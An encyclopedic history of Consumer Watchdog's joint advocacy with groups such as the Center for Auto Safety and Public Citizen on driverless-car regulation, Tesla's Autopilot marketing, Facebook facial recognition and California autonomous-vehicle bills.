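# Consumer Watchdog's coalitions with other advocacy groups on AI and autonomous vehicles

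## Consumer Watchdog and its first joint letters on driverless cars, 2016 to 2018

Consumer Watchdog is a nonprofit consumer advocacy group in Santa Monica, California. It became known for its work on car insurance and later moved into health care, energy, privacy, driverless cars and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2016 it has often worked on cars with the same few organisations, writing to federal officials, petitioning for safety rules and opposing bills in Congress. Many names recur, but each letter has its own list of signers rather than a standing coalition behind it, and Consumer Watchdog is missing from at least one letter it would seem likely to sign.

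Harvey Rosenfield, a public interest lawyer, founded Consumer Watchdog in 1985 as the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights, according to the group's *About Us*. Three years later California voters passed Proposition 103, which Rosenfield wrote and which requires auto insurers to get a regulator's approval before raising rates. Opponents spent over $80 million against it, according to Consumer Watchdog's profile *Harvey Rosenfield*; the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, put the insurance industry's spending at nearly $63 million. The group also files lawsuits and regulatory complaints and seeks press coverage. In July 2016 it sent out a white truck with a sign reading "Tesla Don't Hit Me!", as The Auto Channel (2016) reported, after a Tesla on Autopilot failed to tell a white truck from a bright sky and the Tesla's driver died.

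John M. Simpson, a former journalist who directed the privacy project, signed most of the early letters on cars. Rosenfield signed others, as did president Jamie Court and executive director Carmen Balber. By 2023 Justin Kloczko, a staff advocate, was also signing for the group.

### The partners

Many of these groups trace their origins to Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose campaigns in the 1960s helped bring about federal car safety standards. In 1970 Nader and Consumers Union, the product-testing organisation now called Consumer Reports, founded the Center for Auto Safety in Washington. He founded Public Citizen, a broader consumer lobby, a year later. Rosenfield worked as a staff attorney at Public Citizen's Congress Watch division before starting Consumer Watchdog, and Nader toured California with him to campaign for Proposition 103.

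Joan Claybrook is the main link between the groups. She ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, from 1977 to 1981, then led Public Citizen until 2009. She usually signs as its president emeritus, which leaves some doubt about whether Public Citizen itself has signed. Clarence Ditlow led the Center for Auto Safety until his death in late 2016. Jason Levine succeeded him, and Michael Brooks runs it now. Rosemary Shahan leads Consumers for Auto Reliability and Safety, another regular partner. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research centre founded in 1994, has joined Consumer Watchdog mainly in complaints about data.

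Shared history makes it easy for groups to circulate a draft, but it doesn't show that any of them signed it. Groups act jointly when they sign the same letter or complaint, sponsor a bill together or belong to a named coalition. When they take the same position in separate statements, they act in parallel, and none has agreed to another's wording. A joint signature commits a group only to the text it signed. In December 2018, for instance, twelve groups, including Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen, told senators that a driverless-car bill endangered privacy, but added that only "some of us" had other objections to it.

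### A petition that NHTSA turned down

An agency can ignore a letter asking it to act. A formal petition for a new rule is slightly stronger because federal law gives NHTSA 120 days to grant or deny it. NHTSA can still deny the petition, as it did with Consumer Watchdog's first joint action of 2016.

On 13 January 2016, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook petitioned NHTSA to require automatic emergency braking in all new light vehicles. These systems monitor the road ahead, warn the driver of a likely collision, and brake if the driver does nothing or brakes too weakly. Consumer Watchdog's *Federal Safety Agency Taking Wrong Turn on Robot Cars and Anti-Crash Regulation* (2016) argued against the alternative, a voluntary pact with carmakers, on the grounds that such pacts are negotiated in private and cannot be enforced.

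Two months later NHTSA announced an agreement with twenty carmakers. Consumer Watchdog (2016) and its fellow petitioners wrote again on 23 May, after the 120 days had passed. By their reading, the agreement required very little, because a car travelling at 12 miles per hour only had to slow to 2, while Honda was already selling models that could stop from 40.

NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017. The agency argued that the pact would make braking systems standard up to three years sooner than a rule could, and it cited an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that those three years would prevent 28,000 crashes (Federal Register, 2017). It also saw no market failure to correct. Responding to the complaint about secrecy, the agency said it had published minutes of the negotiations, which recorded a January 2016 meeting with outside groups that included Consumer Watchdog and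 Public Citizen. The notice also lists Public Citizen as a petitioner, whereas Consumer Watchdog had named only Claybrook.

The agency left open the option to regulate later, and it eventually did. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) amends a standard that requires the technology in all new light vehicles, with a deadline of September 2029 according to Consumer Reports. The petitioners therefore got much of what they wanted, though there is no sign that their petition was the reason.

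### The March 2016 letter and what followed

The first joint letter on autonomous vehicles went to Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx and NHTSA head Mark Rosekind on 3 March 2016. Simpson, Ditlow, Shahan and William Wallace of Consumers Union signed for their four organisations. Claybrook also signed, although the letter does not list Public Citizen among the groups it represents.

The timing mattered. In January the department had promised a model policy for the states within six months. In February a NHTSA letter to Google became public, in which the agency accepted that a self-driving system, rather than a person, could count as a car's driver. Yet the department had not held "a single public proceeding focused on autonomous vehicles", Consumer Watchdog (2016) and the other signers wrote. They asked for three things:

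- a public docket for all documents on the subject, including any company's request for an exemption from safety rules
- a public meeting well before the model policy came out
- a meeting between officials and safety advocates

They backed this with data that companies testing in California had to report. Over 15 months, Google's cars drove 424,331 miles in self-driving mode, and a human took control 341 times, or about once every 1,240 miles. In 272 cases the technology failed and handed back control, and in the other 69 the test driver chose to step in. These figures are good evidence that the cars of 2015 needed a safety driver, a trained person ready to take control, but much weaker evidence of how many of those cases would have ended in a crash.

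Rosekind replied on 15 March that the suggestions "fit well with our efforts to fulfill the agency's goals", according to Simpson's *NHTSA To Hold Public Meetings On Robot Cars*. Three days later the agency gave formal notice of a public meeting in Washington on 8 April, with a second to follow in California and a docket for written comments. Simpson presented the meetings as coming after the groups' letter, which they did, but it is harder to say whether they came because of it. Rosekind's reply is consistent with either possibility. The formal notice, NHTSA's *Guidelines for the Safe Deployment and Operation of Automated Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2016), cited the department's own plans for the year and did not mention the letter.

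At the April meeting, Simpson and Claybrook agreed with the car industry, at least on procedure. Paul Scullion of the Association of Global Automakers, a trade group for foreign carmakers, told NHTSA not to bind itself to "arbitrary, self-imposed deadlines", according to a press report that Consumer Watchdog reposted as *Automakers, Safety Advocates Warn U.S. Over Rush To Deploy Autonomous Cars*. Rosekind answered that companies would keep putting the technology on the road whether or not the agency gave guidance. No document links the advocates to the carmakers, and their reasons differed.

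The advocates' tone hardened over the summer. On 13 July, Claybrook, Ditlow, Shahan and Simpson wrote to President Obama demanding an end to his administration's "undue haste", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Safety Advocates Decry ‘Undue Haste’ In Putting Self-Driving Cars On Road* (2016). They cited the Florida death and wanted Obama to stop Foxx and Rosekind from issuing their guidance. Consumer Watchdog described the Tesla in that crash as self-driving, but Autopilot was driver assistance, which needs an attentive human throughout.

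Later that month Claybrook, Ditlow, Balber and Simpson, this time without Shahan, challenged Rosekind to produce the data behind his claim that automation could prevent 19 of every 20 crashes. NHTSA gave its reasoning in its 2017 denial of the braking petition, saying that human choices or errors lie behind 94 percent of crashes. That figure doesn't account for any new mistakes that automated systems might make, which were the advocates' concern.

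The department issued its guidance in September 2016 anyway. Just before that, Consumer Watchdog (2016) wrote to Obama again, this time alone, and set out five principles for any rulemaking. Two of them were that federal policy should not override state law and that regulators should not leave for jobs in the industry.

### The bills in Congress

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, became the main dispute once Congress took up driverless cars. *Senate Hearing 115-279* lists a letter of 14 June 2017 from Rosenfield, Simpson and Claybrook to Senators John Thune and Bill Nelson. EPIC had written to the same senators a day earlier.

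That year's House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would have let manufacturers sell large numbers of vehicles that did not meet existing safety standards. It would also have stopped states from filling the gaps in federal rules. On 5 September seven safety and consumer organisations asked House members to fix the bill. The National Consumers League's *Advocates’ joint letter on autonomous vehicle legislation being considered by the House* (2017) lists the signers: Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, Citizens for Reliable and Safe Highways (for which Claybrook signed), the Center for Auto Safety, the Consumer Federation of America, the National Consumers League, the Trauma Foundation and the Truck Safety Coalition.

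Consumer Watchdog did not sign the letter. It agreed about preemption but issued its own statement, in which Simpson warned that the bill "leaves us at the mercy of manufacturers". Consumers Union also wrote separately. In its *CU letter to the US House on the SELF DRIVE Act*, it granted that several parts of the bill would help consumers but judged the bill as a whole not ready to become law. These groups had signed a letter together eighteen months earlier.

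Business groups wanted the bill. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Howard (2017) praised it as technologically neutral and good for coordination, innovation and competition. Carmakers had a practical interest in coordination because they would otherwise face different rules in different states. The advocates replied that a single national rulebook would be worth having only after the rules had been written.

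In 2018 Consumer Watchdog joined large coalitions. In March Simpson signed a letter urging Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao to set minimum standards, along with the Center for Auto Safety, Public Citizen, Consumers for Auto Reliability and Safety and about twenty others. A larger coalition responded to the Senate's bill, the AV START Act. According to Streetsblog's *Senators Want to Sneak Safety Exemptions for Self-Driving Cars Into Law* (2018), the bill would have preempted state and local safety rules without setting federal ones, and within three years each manufacturer could have sold 100,000 vehicles exempt from many existing standards.

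Simpson signed the coalition's June letter, *Letter to Senate on AV START Act* (2018), and its 16 July letter, *Letter to Senate on AV START Act* (2018). Both were also signed by the Center for Auto Safety, Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America, and cycling and walking groups such as Transportation Alternatives and Walk San Francisco. Streetsblog counted 65 organisations in July. By 28 November there were more than 75, according to Consumer Watchdog (2018), which had joined another letter that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety delivered to senators. The signers wanted fewer exemptions, minimum federal standards for what a vehicle can "see" and for how it hands control back to a person, and no preemption until such standards existed. Congress never passed the bill, but with so many organisations opposing it, Consumer Watchdog's influence on that outcome is impossible to measure.

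The old partners reunited in January 2026 over a new SELF DRIVE Act. Their letter to two House subcommittee leaders, *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026), was signed by Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety, Public Citizen, Consumers for Auto Reliability and Safety, the Center for Justice & Democracy, Kids and Car Safety, the League of American Bicyclists, the National Association of Consumer Advocates, People Power United, Texas Watch, Tzedek DC and the engineering firm BioInjury. One official signed for three truck-safety groups.

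The signers said the bill would displace state rules if a manufacturer only wrote a "safety case" and kept it on file. They compared this to "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves, grade themselves". They also wanted a ban on contracts that force injured customers into private arbitration. The bill defined the automated system as the driver, an idea NHTSA had accepted for Google ten years earlier. The signers objected that nobody can ticket software or suspend its licence, and asked Congress to name the manufacturer as the driver instead.

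### Facial recognition complaints with EPIC

Consumer Watchdog's joint work with EPIC concerned Facebook. In 2011 the two groups, together with the Center for Digital Democracy and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Facebook was collecting biometric data without users' consent. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. USA Today's *Facebook's facial recognition violates user privacy, watchdog groups plan to tell FTC* (2018) names all four groups.

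A larger group filed another complaint on 6 April 2018, after Facebook began routinely scanning uploaded photos for matching faces. EPIC's *In re Facebook and Facial Recognition* (2018) lists Consumer Watchdog, Consumer Action, the Consumer Federation of America, the Southern Poverty Law Center and U.S. PIRG among the signers. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse appears in only one of the page's two lists. The complainants asked the FTC to stop the scanning unless users opted in, and to make Facebook delete face templates it had wrongly obtained.

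EPIC argued that the FTC had to act on this complaint, although it is free to ignore ordinary ones. Facebook was already under a 2011 consent order, a binding settlement with the Commission, and in EPIC's view the law requires the FTC to enforce its own orders.

### Separate comments in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying autonomous vehicles. When it rewrote its rules, Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Auto Safety each filed alone.

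The DMV's autumn 2016 draft would have allowed driverless cars on public roads if the manufacturer submitted NHTSA's 15-point safety checklist, which was voluntary and had no pass mark. At a workshop that October, Balber asked the DMV to keep driverless cars off the roads until enforceable federal standards existed, but Consumer Watchdog (2016) also applauded the draft's privacy protections and its limits on advertising.

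Simpson made the argument more fully in April 2017. "The proposed regulations rely on federal safety standards. There are none," he wrote in comments that Consumer Watchdog (2017) published. He was right on the facts, and the DMV conceded in its own statement of reasons that NHTSA had adopted no rules for self-driving vehicles. The group's headline demand was that California wait for the federal government, but its comments also urged the state to enact its own standards. In the meantime, it would have let the testing rules proceed with amendments but held back nearly all the deployment rules. It made an exception for a ban on marketing a car as autonomous when it is not, which it wanted as soon as possible.

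Supporters of lighter regulation drew the opposite conclusion from the same checklist. R Street's *Coalition provides comments on California’s proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles* (2016), from a free-market think tank and its allies, welcomed the revised draft as better for Californians' safety and for consumers generally. The coalition argued that because the federal guidance was voluntary, California should not make it compulsory or judge who complied. It also wanted to drop the requirement for local approval of driverless tests, which could produce a patchwork of city rules. Consumer Watchdog wanted the regulations to require proof of that approval.

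The two safety groups agreed most closely about a clause the DMV added in 2017, which made manufacturers responsible for a vehicle's safe operation only if the owner had maintained it to the company's specifications. On 25 October, the Center for Auto Safety (2017) supported many of the DMV's proposals but said this one put an impossible burden on owners. It asked whether a missed oil change would excuse the manufacturer.

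Three weeks later, in Consumer Watchdog's *DMV Overreached* (2017), Court and Simpson criticized the same clause on other grounds. They traced it to a letter from General Motors, whose author had been NHTSA's chief lawyer when the agency told Google that a computer could be a driver. They argued that only the courts and the legislature had the power to decide liability, and they threatened a legal challenge if the DMV kept the clause, which the Center for Auto Safety had not done.

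## The complaints with the Center for Auto Safety about Tesla's Autopilot, 2018 to 2026

Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Auto Safety had commented separately on California's driverless-car rules, but they worked together on Tesla. Between May 2018 and July 2019, they signed four letters with no other groups, two to the FTC and two to the California DMV. In each, their basic complaint was that Tesla sold driver assistance under names and slogans that led buyers to think the car could drive itself.

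*Consumer Groups Ask U.S. Agency To Probe Tesla 'Autopilot' Ads* (Shepardson and Sage, Reuters, 2018) describes Autopilot, released in 2015, as an enhanced cruise control that partly automates steering and braking. Engineers grade such systems on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. Autopilot is at Level 2, where the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must be ready to take over when alerted. Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Auto Safety argued that a company deceives buyers by marketing a Level 2 car as if it were Level 3 or higher, even if it never mentions the levels.

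### The first letter to the FTC

On 23 May 2018, Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety and John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog wrote to FTC Chairman Joseph Simons. Their letter, *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising and Marketing*, accused Tesla of violating Section 5 of the FTC Act.

Under a policy statement that the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to mislead, it must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The company need not have intended to deceive anyone. The groups' argument fits this test:

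1. The name Autopilot, Tesla's advertising and the statements of its chief executive, Elon Musk, lead reasonable buyers to believe that the car drives itself.
2. The car does not drive itself and needs a driver's constant attention.
3. Buyers who hold the false belief pay less attention than they otherwise would.
4. People have died or suffered injuries as a result.
5. Tesla's marketing is therefore deceptive under Section 5.

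The fourth step is not strictly necessary, because a claim can be material before anyone is hurt. The groups used the crashes mainly to show why the FTC should hurry.

The two groups began with Tesla's website, which displayed "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars" in large type. Below it was a video of a Tesla driving through a suburb, which opened with text stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Musk had posted a similar video in October 2016. Three months later, he was asked when the full self-driving features would noticeably surpass the existing ones, and he answered "3 months maybe, 6 months definitely".

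The groups also objected to the name "Autopilot." They argued that Americans associate the word with airliners, a comparison Musk himself had made in 2014. But airline pilots, unlike Tesla owners, must train extensively before they may use such a system, and federal regulators set strict requirements for the equipment in airliners that they did not set for Tesla's.

The groups also cited New York Times and NPR headlines that called Teslas self-driving, reasoning that ordinary buyers were even easier to mislead than journalists. Consumer Watchdog itself had used the same description in July 2016.

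The letter also challenged Tesla's safety claims. After a fatal crash in March 2018, Tesla said the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 percent. NHTSA, the source of the figure, said on 2 May that it had not assessed how effective Autopilot was. It had compared cars that had the system with cars that did not, and its data did not show whether anyone had switched the system on. This complaint was well supported, and it did not depend on what the word "Autopilot" suggests to people.

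In the same statement, Tesla wrote that it expected autonomous cars to be ten times safer than others. The groups called this a blatant lie, arguing that Tesla was describing its own vehicles as autonomous. They overreached, because the sentence reads more naturally as a forecast about autonomous cars in general.

### What the crashes could prove

The letter relied on three crashes. In May 2016, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Model S hit a tractor-trailer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, found that Brown had his hands on the wheel for about 30 seconds of the 37.5 minutes he used Autopilot. It concluded that he had relied on the system too much and had not understood its limits.

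In March 2018 a Model X on Autopilot in California hit a crash attenuator, a roadside device that absorbs impacts, and its driver was killed. Tesla said he had at least five seconds of clear view before the crash. In May a woman in Utah drove her Model S into a fire truck at 60 miles per hour and broke her ankle. She admitted she had been looking at her phone, and she had not touched the wheel for 80 seconds.

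These cases are good evidence that the drivers were inattentive, but weaker evidence of why. The groups conceded that nobody could know exactly what the two dead drivers had been doing, and they did not connect any of the three drivers to a particular advertisement. The NTSB's finding about Brown comes closest to showing a cause because it identifies a misunderstanding, but a driver can misunderstand a system without being misled by its manufacturer.

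On a call with analysts that May, Musk had offered another explanation, saying the issue was "more one of complacency, like we get used to it". The groups took this as an admission that customers were confused. His remark fits at least as well with drivers who know what a Level 2 system is but stop watching after many uneventful trips. A 2015 study for NHTSA, which the groups also cited, found that some people in partly automated cars prioritised other tasks over monitoring the car. This only partly supports the third step of the argument, because drivers might behave this way whatever the system is called.

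Although the accusation was serious, the groups asked the FTC only for a timely investigation. They did not ask it to fine Tesla, ban the Autopilot name or order refunds. Simpson added in their joint press release that the same technology could improve safety if Tesla marketed it responsibly (Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, 2018).

### Tesla's warnings

Tesla could answer that it had told drivers the truth. It warned them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take control, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocacy Groups Ask Federal Regulator To Investigate Tesla’s Autopilot*. The car also alerted drivers who kept their hands off the wheel for too long. Those alerts are a better defence than anything on a website because drivers get them while the car is moving. Someone who believed the advertisement when they bought the car might well know better after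 a week of alerts.

Such warnings give companies only limited protection under deception law. The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement leaves, and it said in its 1983 statement that accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, since reasonable people may read only the headline. A disclaimer works best when it is prominent and explains the claim. If it contradicts the claim, the buyer gets two incompatible messages, and the false one is usually in larger type.

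In the Los Angeles Times' *DMV probing whether Tesla violates state regulations with self-driving claims* (2021), Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in automated-vehicle law at the University of South Carolina, similarly called the fine print a weak defence against a charge of deceptive marketing. He cited the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. A Munich court had already ruled in July 2020 that Tesla misled consumers, and had ordered Tesla's German subsidiary to stop using phrases such as "full potential for autonomous driving".

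The groups answered in 2018 that the prompts were too easy to defeat. Tesla had considered using cameras or other sensors to check whether drivers were watching the road but decided against it, and other companies sold devices that simulated a driver's hands on the steering wheel. The groups accepted that these features were not advertising, but said they were part of the reason a sensible person might conclude that the car could drive itself.

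### The DMV letters and the second round

A week after writing to the FTC, Levine and Simpson took the complaint to Jean Shiomoto, then director of the California DMV. They relied on Section 228.28 of the state's autonomous vehicle regulations, a newly adopted rule that bars manufacturers from describing a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the state's definition. Consumer Watchdog had pressed for such a ban in 2017.

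The legal argument in Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog's *Request for Investigation of Illegal, Misleading and Dangerous Statements in Marketing* (2018) was simpler than the federal one. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle covers Levels 3 to 5 and excludes driver assistance, so a Tesla on Autopilot did not qualify. It was harder to show that Tesla had described its cars as autonomous, because it mostly used other words. The groups argued that Tesla's statements made the cars seem autonomous, and that Tesla knew or should have known this.

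On 25 July 2019 the two groups complained to both agencies again. Levine signed for the Center for Auto Safety, and Adam Scow, a senior advocate, replaced Simpson as Consumer Watchdog's signatory. There had been another death on 1 March, when a Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, hit a semitrailer that had pulled out across its path. The impact sheared off the car's roof. Preliminary data showed that the driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash and that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for about the last eight seconds. Neither the driver nor the system tried to avoid the trailer.

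In *Advocacy Groups Ask FTC & DMV to Investigate Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the groups called the crash almost identical to the one in Williston. The similarity matters because Tesla had known for nearly three years that a car on Autopilot could drive into the side of a truck. But the similarity is better evidence of a persistent technical weakness than of deception, and the data could not show what the driver believed.

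Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog's *Renewed Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising* (2019) had better evidence about the effect of the name "Autopilot." The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had asked more than 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe while using various Level 2 systems, identified by name. For Autopilot, 48 percent thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, and no more than 33 percent thought so for any other system. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the name, which the crashes could not do, although the survey measured what people said and not how they drove.

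Musk had also weakened Tesla's defence that it warned drivers. In a December 2018 interview on *60 Minutes*, he switched on Autopilot and rested his hands on his stomach, although the Model 3 owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. A month later he told investors that Tesla already had "full self-driving capability on highways". The renewed letter contrasted remarks like these with the small print on Tesla's website, which acknowledged that drivers had to supervise the car.

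Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog's *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising and Marketing* (2019), the parallel letter to the DMV, was addressed to the incoming director, Steve Gordon, and copied to the governor's chief of staff. In it, the groups cited Section 228.28 again and complained that both agencies had failed to act the first time. They also said they would ask the state attorney general to investigate under California's consumer protection laws, including Section 1770(a)(5) of the Civil Code, which forbids sellers to claim qualities that their goods do not have. A footnote described a plan to approach attorneys general in other states, which it attributed only to the Center for Auto Safety.

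### Federal officials

NHTSA made a separate complaint about Tesla to the FTC in 2018, but it concerned an October blog post about the safety of the Model 3, not the name Autopilot. NHTSA sent Musk a cease-and-desist letter and asked the FTC to consider whether the post's statements were unfair or deceptive, The Verge reported. Tesla's claims did not follow NHTSA's guidelines on advertising crash ratings, according to AutoInformed. The referral became public only in August 2019, after the legal nonprofit PlainSite obtained the documents.

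In August 2021, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC to investigate how Tesla marketed its automation. Blumenthal pointed out that others had repeatedly asked the agency to act on Tesla's self-driving claims. After reporting that remark, Roll Call (2021) mentioned the groups' 2018 complaint and NHTSA's referral. An FTC spokesman confirmed that the agency had received the senators' letter but declined to comment further.

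The groups' two complaints led to no known FTC action against Tesla. The agency usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the matter and dropped it.

NHTSA came closer to the groups' position several years later. In May 2024 an official in its defects office told Tesla by email that the company's public statements implied its cars could drive themselves, and asked it to "revisit its communications", according to ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*. The agency published the request that November, during an investigation of crashes involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance package. NHTSA has no power to regulate car advertising, so it could only ask Tesla to make changes.

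### California's case against Tesla

The California DMV confirmed in May 2021 that it was reviewing Tesla's use of the term "full self-driving". It brought formal charges in its *Accusation* (2022), served on 28 July, seeking to suspend or revoke Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state and asking for restitution where customers had lost money. The department later gave November 2023 as the date of its accusations against Tesla's dealer and manufacturer licences, possibly because it had revised the charges by then.

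The DMV objected to the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also quoted Tesla's promise that the system could make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla stated in a disclaimer that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued that this disclaimer contradicted the original claims, was itself misleading and did not "cure the violation".

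Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long to object, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). In June 2024 an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case, without deciding whether the accusations were true, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

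Tesla lost after a hearing held from 21 to 25 July 2025. The judge found that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026) and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December, the department adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

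Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it now stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV confirmed that it would suspend neither of Tesla's licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla also discontinued Autopilot itself in the United States and Canada, according to Carscoops (2026).

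Tesla, however, asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order in a complaint dated 13 February, four days before the DMV cleared the company. Tesla said the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). According to ArcaMax, it wanted to regain the right to use both terms.

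On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California pursue class actions, Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported. The customers had not proved that they all saw the same statement on Tesla's website about its cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The DMV did not face that obstacle. The two groups had opened their evidence in 2018 with a claim about hardware on the same website. The customers' setback helps explain why the groups had gone to regulators, who can act on what an advertisement is likely to convey without tracing which buyers read it.

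### How much credit the two groups can take

The outcome in California was close to what the groups had wanted, but nothing in the DMV's 2022 accusation shows that they caused it. The accusation does not mention the groups or their letters, and its evidence is marketing that Tesla published between May 2021 and July 2022, well after the second complaint. The DMV's announcements of December 2025 and February 2026 do not mention the groups either.

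The DMV relied mainly on Section 11713(a) of the Vehicle Code and did not use Section 228.28, the rule the groups had invoked twice. Section 11713(a) prohibits statements that the seller knows, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading, as California DMV (2015) explained in a memo. A violation of that section was probably easier to prove, since the department did not have to show that Tesla had called its cars autonomous. The DMV did cite Section 1770(a)(5) of the Civil Code, which the groups had named in 2019 as a basis for action by the attorney general, but any California lawyer working on false advertising would likely consider that provision.

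By the time the DMV confirmed its review in 2021, it had several other reasons to act. Drivers were posting videos of themselves in the back seat while the car drove, and the highway patrol had just arrested a man for doing this on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. NHTSA had more than 20 Tesla investigations open, and the Munich ruling had come almost a year earlier.

The record shows that the groups put the central argument to the DMV three years before it confirmed a review and more than seven years before it ruled against Tesla, and that the press still cited their 2018 complaint when the senators took up the issue. Their letters may even have helped Tesla, which argued in its defence that the DMV had known about the names for years and done nothing. The groups had written to the DMV about one of those names in May 2018, and they wrote again a year later to complain that it had not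 acted.

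## California bills on driverless vehicles and AI, 2023 to 2026

Consumer Watchdog signed its Tesla letters with one partner, the Center for Auto Safety. In the California legislature it often shared the aims of labour unions, but no letter that it signed with a union on the bills below has been found. Its position can be inferred from its own commentary and from the analyses that committee staff write before hearings. These analyses usually end with a list of registered support, which names the organisations that formally back the bill. Groups register separately, so appearing on the same list does not show that they worked together. A sponsor does more, usually proposing the bill to a legislator and campaigning for it.

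### A safety driver in heavy trucks

AB 2286, by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, covered autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. The version described in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2024) would allow them on public roads only with a trained safety driver on board.

Lifting that requirement would have taken years. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)*, the DMV would first have had to report on the vehicles' safety and their effect on jobs by 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever came later. Legislators would then have held a hearing. The DMV could have allowed driverless deployment no sooner than a year after that, and only if the legislature and the governor expressly agreed.

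At the time, the DMV did not allow autonomous vehicles of that weight on the road, with or without a safety driver, so the bill would not have removed any driverless trucks. The dispute was over who should decide when driverless trucks could begin operating.

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted to leave that to the DMV. They pointed out that the DMV had held only two workshops on trucks and had not yet published draft rules, and they called AB 2286 a "draconian step". Governor Gavin Newsom had taken a similar view in 2023 when he vetoed a nearly identical bill, AB 316, as unnecessary. The 41 registered opponents of AB 2286 included Tesla, Uber and Volvo, as well as the World Blind Union.

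Committee staff doubted that the DMV deserved so much trust. The DMV did not suspend the robotaxi company Cruise until 24 days after one of its cars drove over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and it acted only after discovering that Cruise had not shown it the whole video. Before that, it had let Cruise expand despite repeated breakdowns in San Francisco. This is good evidence of lax supervision, but weaker evidence about trucks, because the incidents involved light cars, mostly on city streets.

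Sixteen organisations had registered support for the bill by April 2024. Most were unions, including the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, and the others included the League of California Cities. Consumer Watchdog was not on the list, but it favoured the bill. In Consumer Watchdog's *CA Legislature Advances A Number of Tech and Privacy Bills*, Justin Kloczko wrote that the bill should let the technology develop safely, and credited "a consortium of labor" with backing it. He also wrongly implied that heavy trucks could already be tested without a safety driver. Unless Consumer Watchdog registered later in the session, it supported the bill separately from these organisations.

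### Public reports of crashes and disengagements

Consumer Watchdog formally supported AB 3061, a bill by Assemblymember Matt Haney that addressed a gap in the DMV's reporting rules. Companies with a testing permit had to report collisions within ten days and disengagements (when autonomous mode is switched off because the technology has failed or safety requires it) once a year. Companies with a deployment permit had to report neither, so the DMV received less information once a car went into everyday service. Consumer Watchdog made this point in its own letter of support, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *AB 3061 (Haney)* (2024).

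From July 2025, manufacturers would have had to report every collision, traffic violation and disengagement, and any incident in which a disabled passenger faced discrimination or could not get access. The DMV would have published the reports within 30 days, and members of the public could have submitted their own. Fines could have reached $26,315 a day, or about $131.6 million for a related series of violations, similar to NHTSA's.

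The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association called the requirements "unworkable and duplicative". They did partly duplicate existing rules, because robotaxi companies already sent quarterly data to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. But committee staff found no sign that the DMV looked at those reports, and the bill required much more detail. Staff were more worried about the provision on reporting disability discrimination. To comply, a company might have to find out whether a passenger was disabled, and it could face a large fine for an incident it did not know about.

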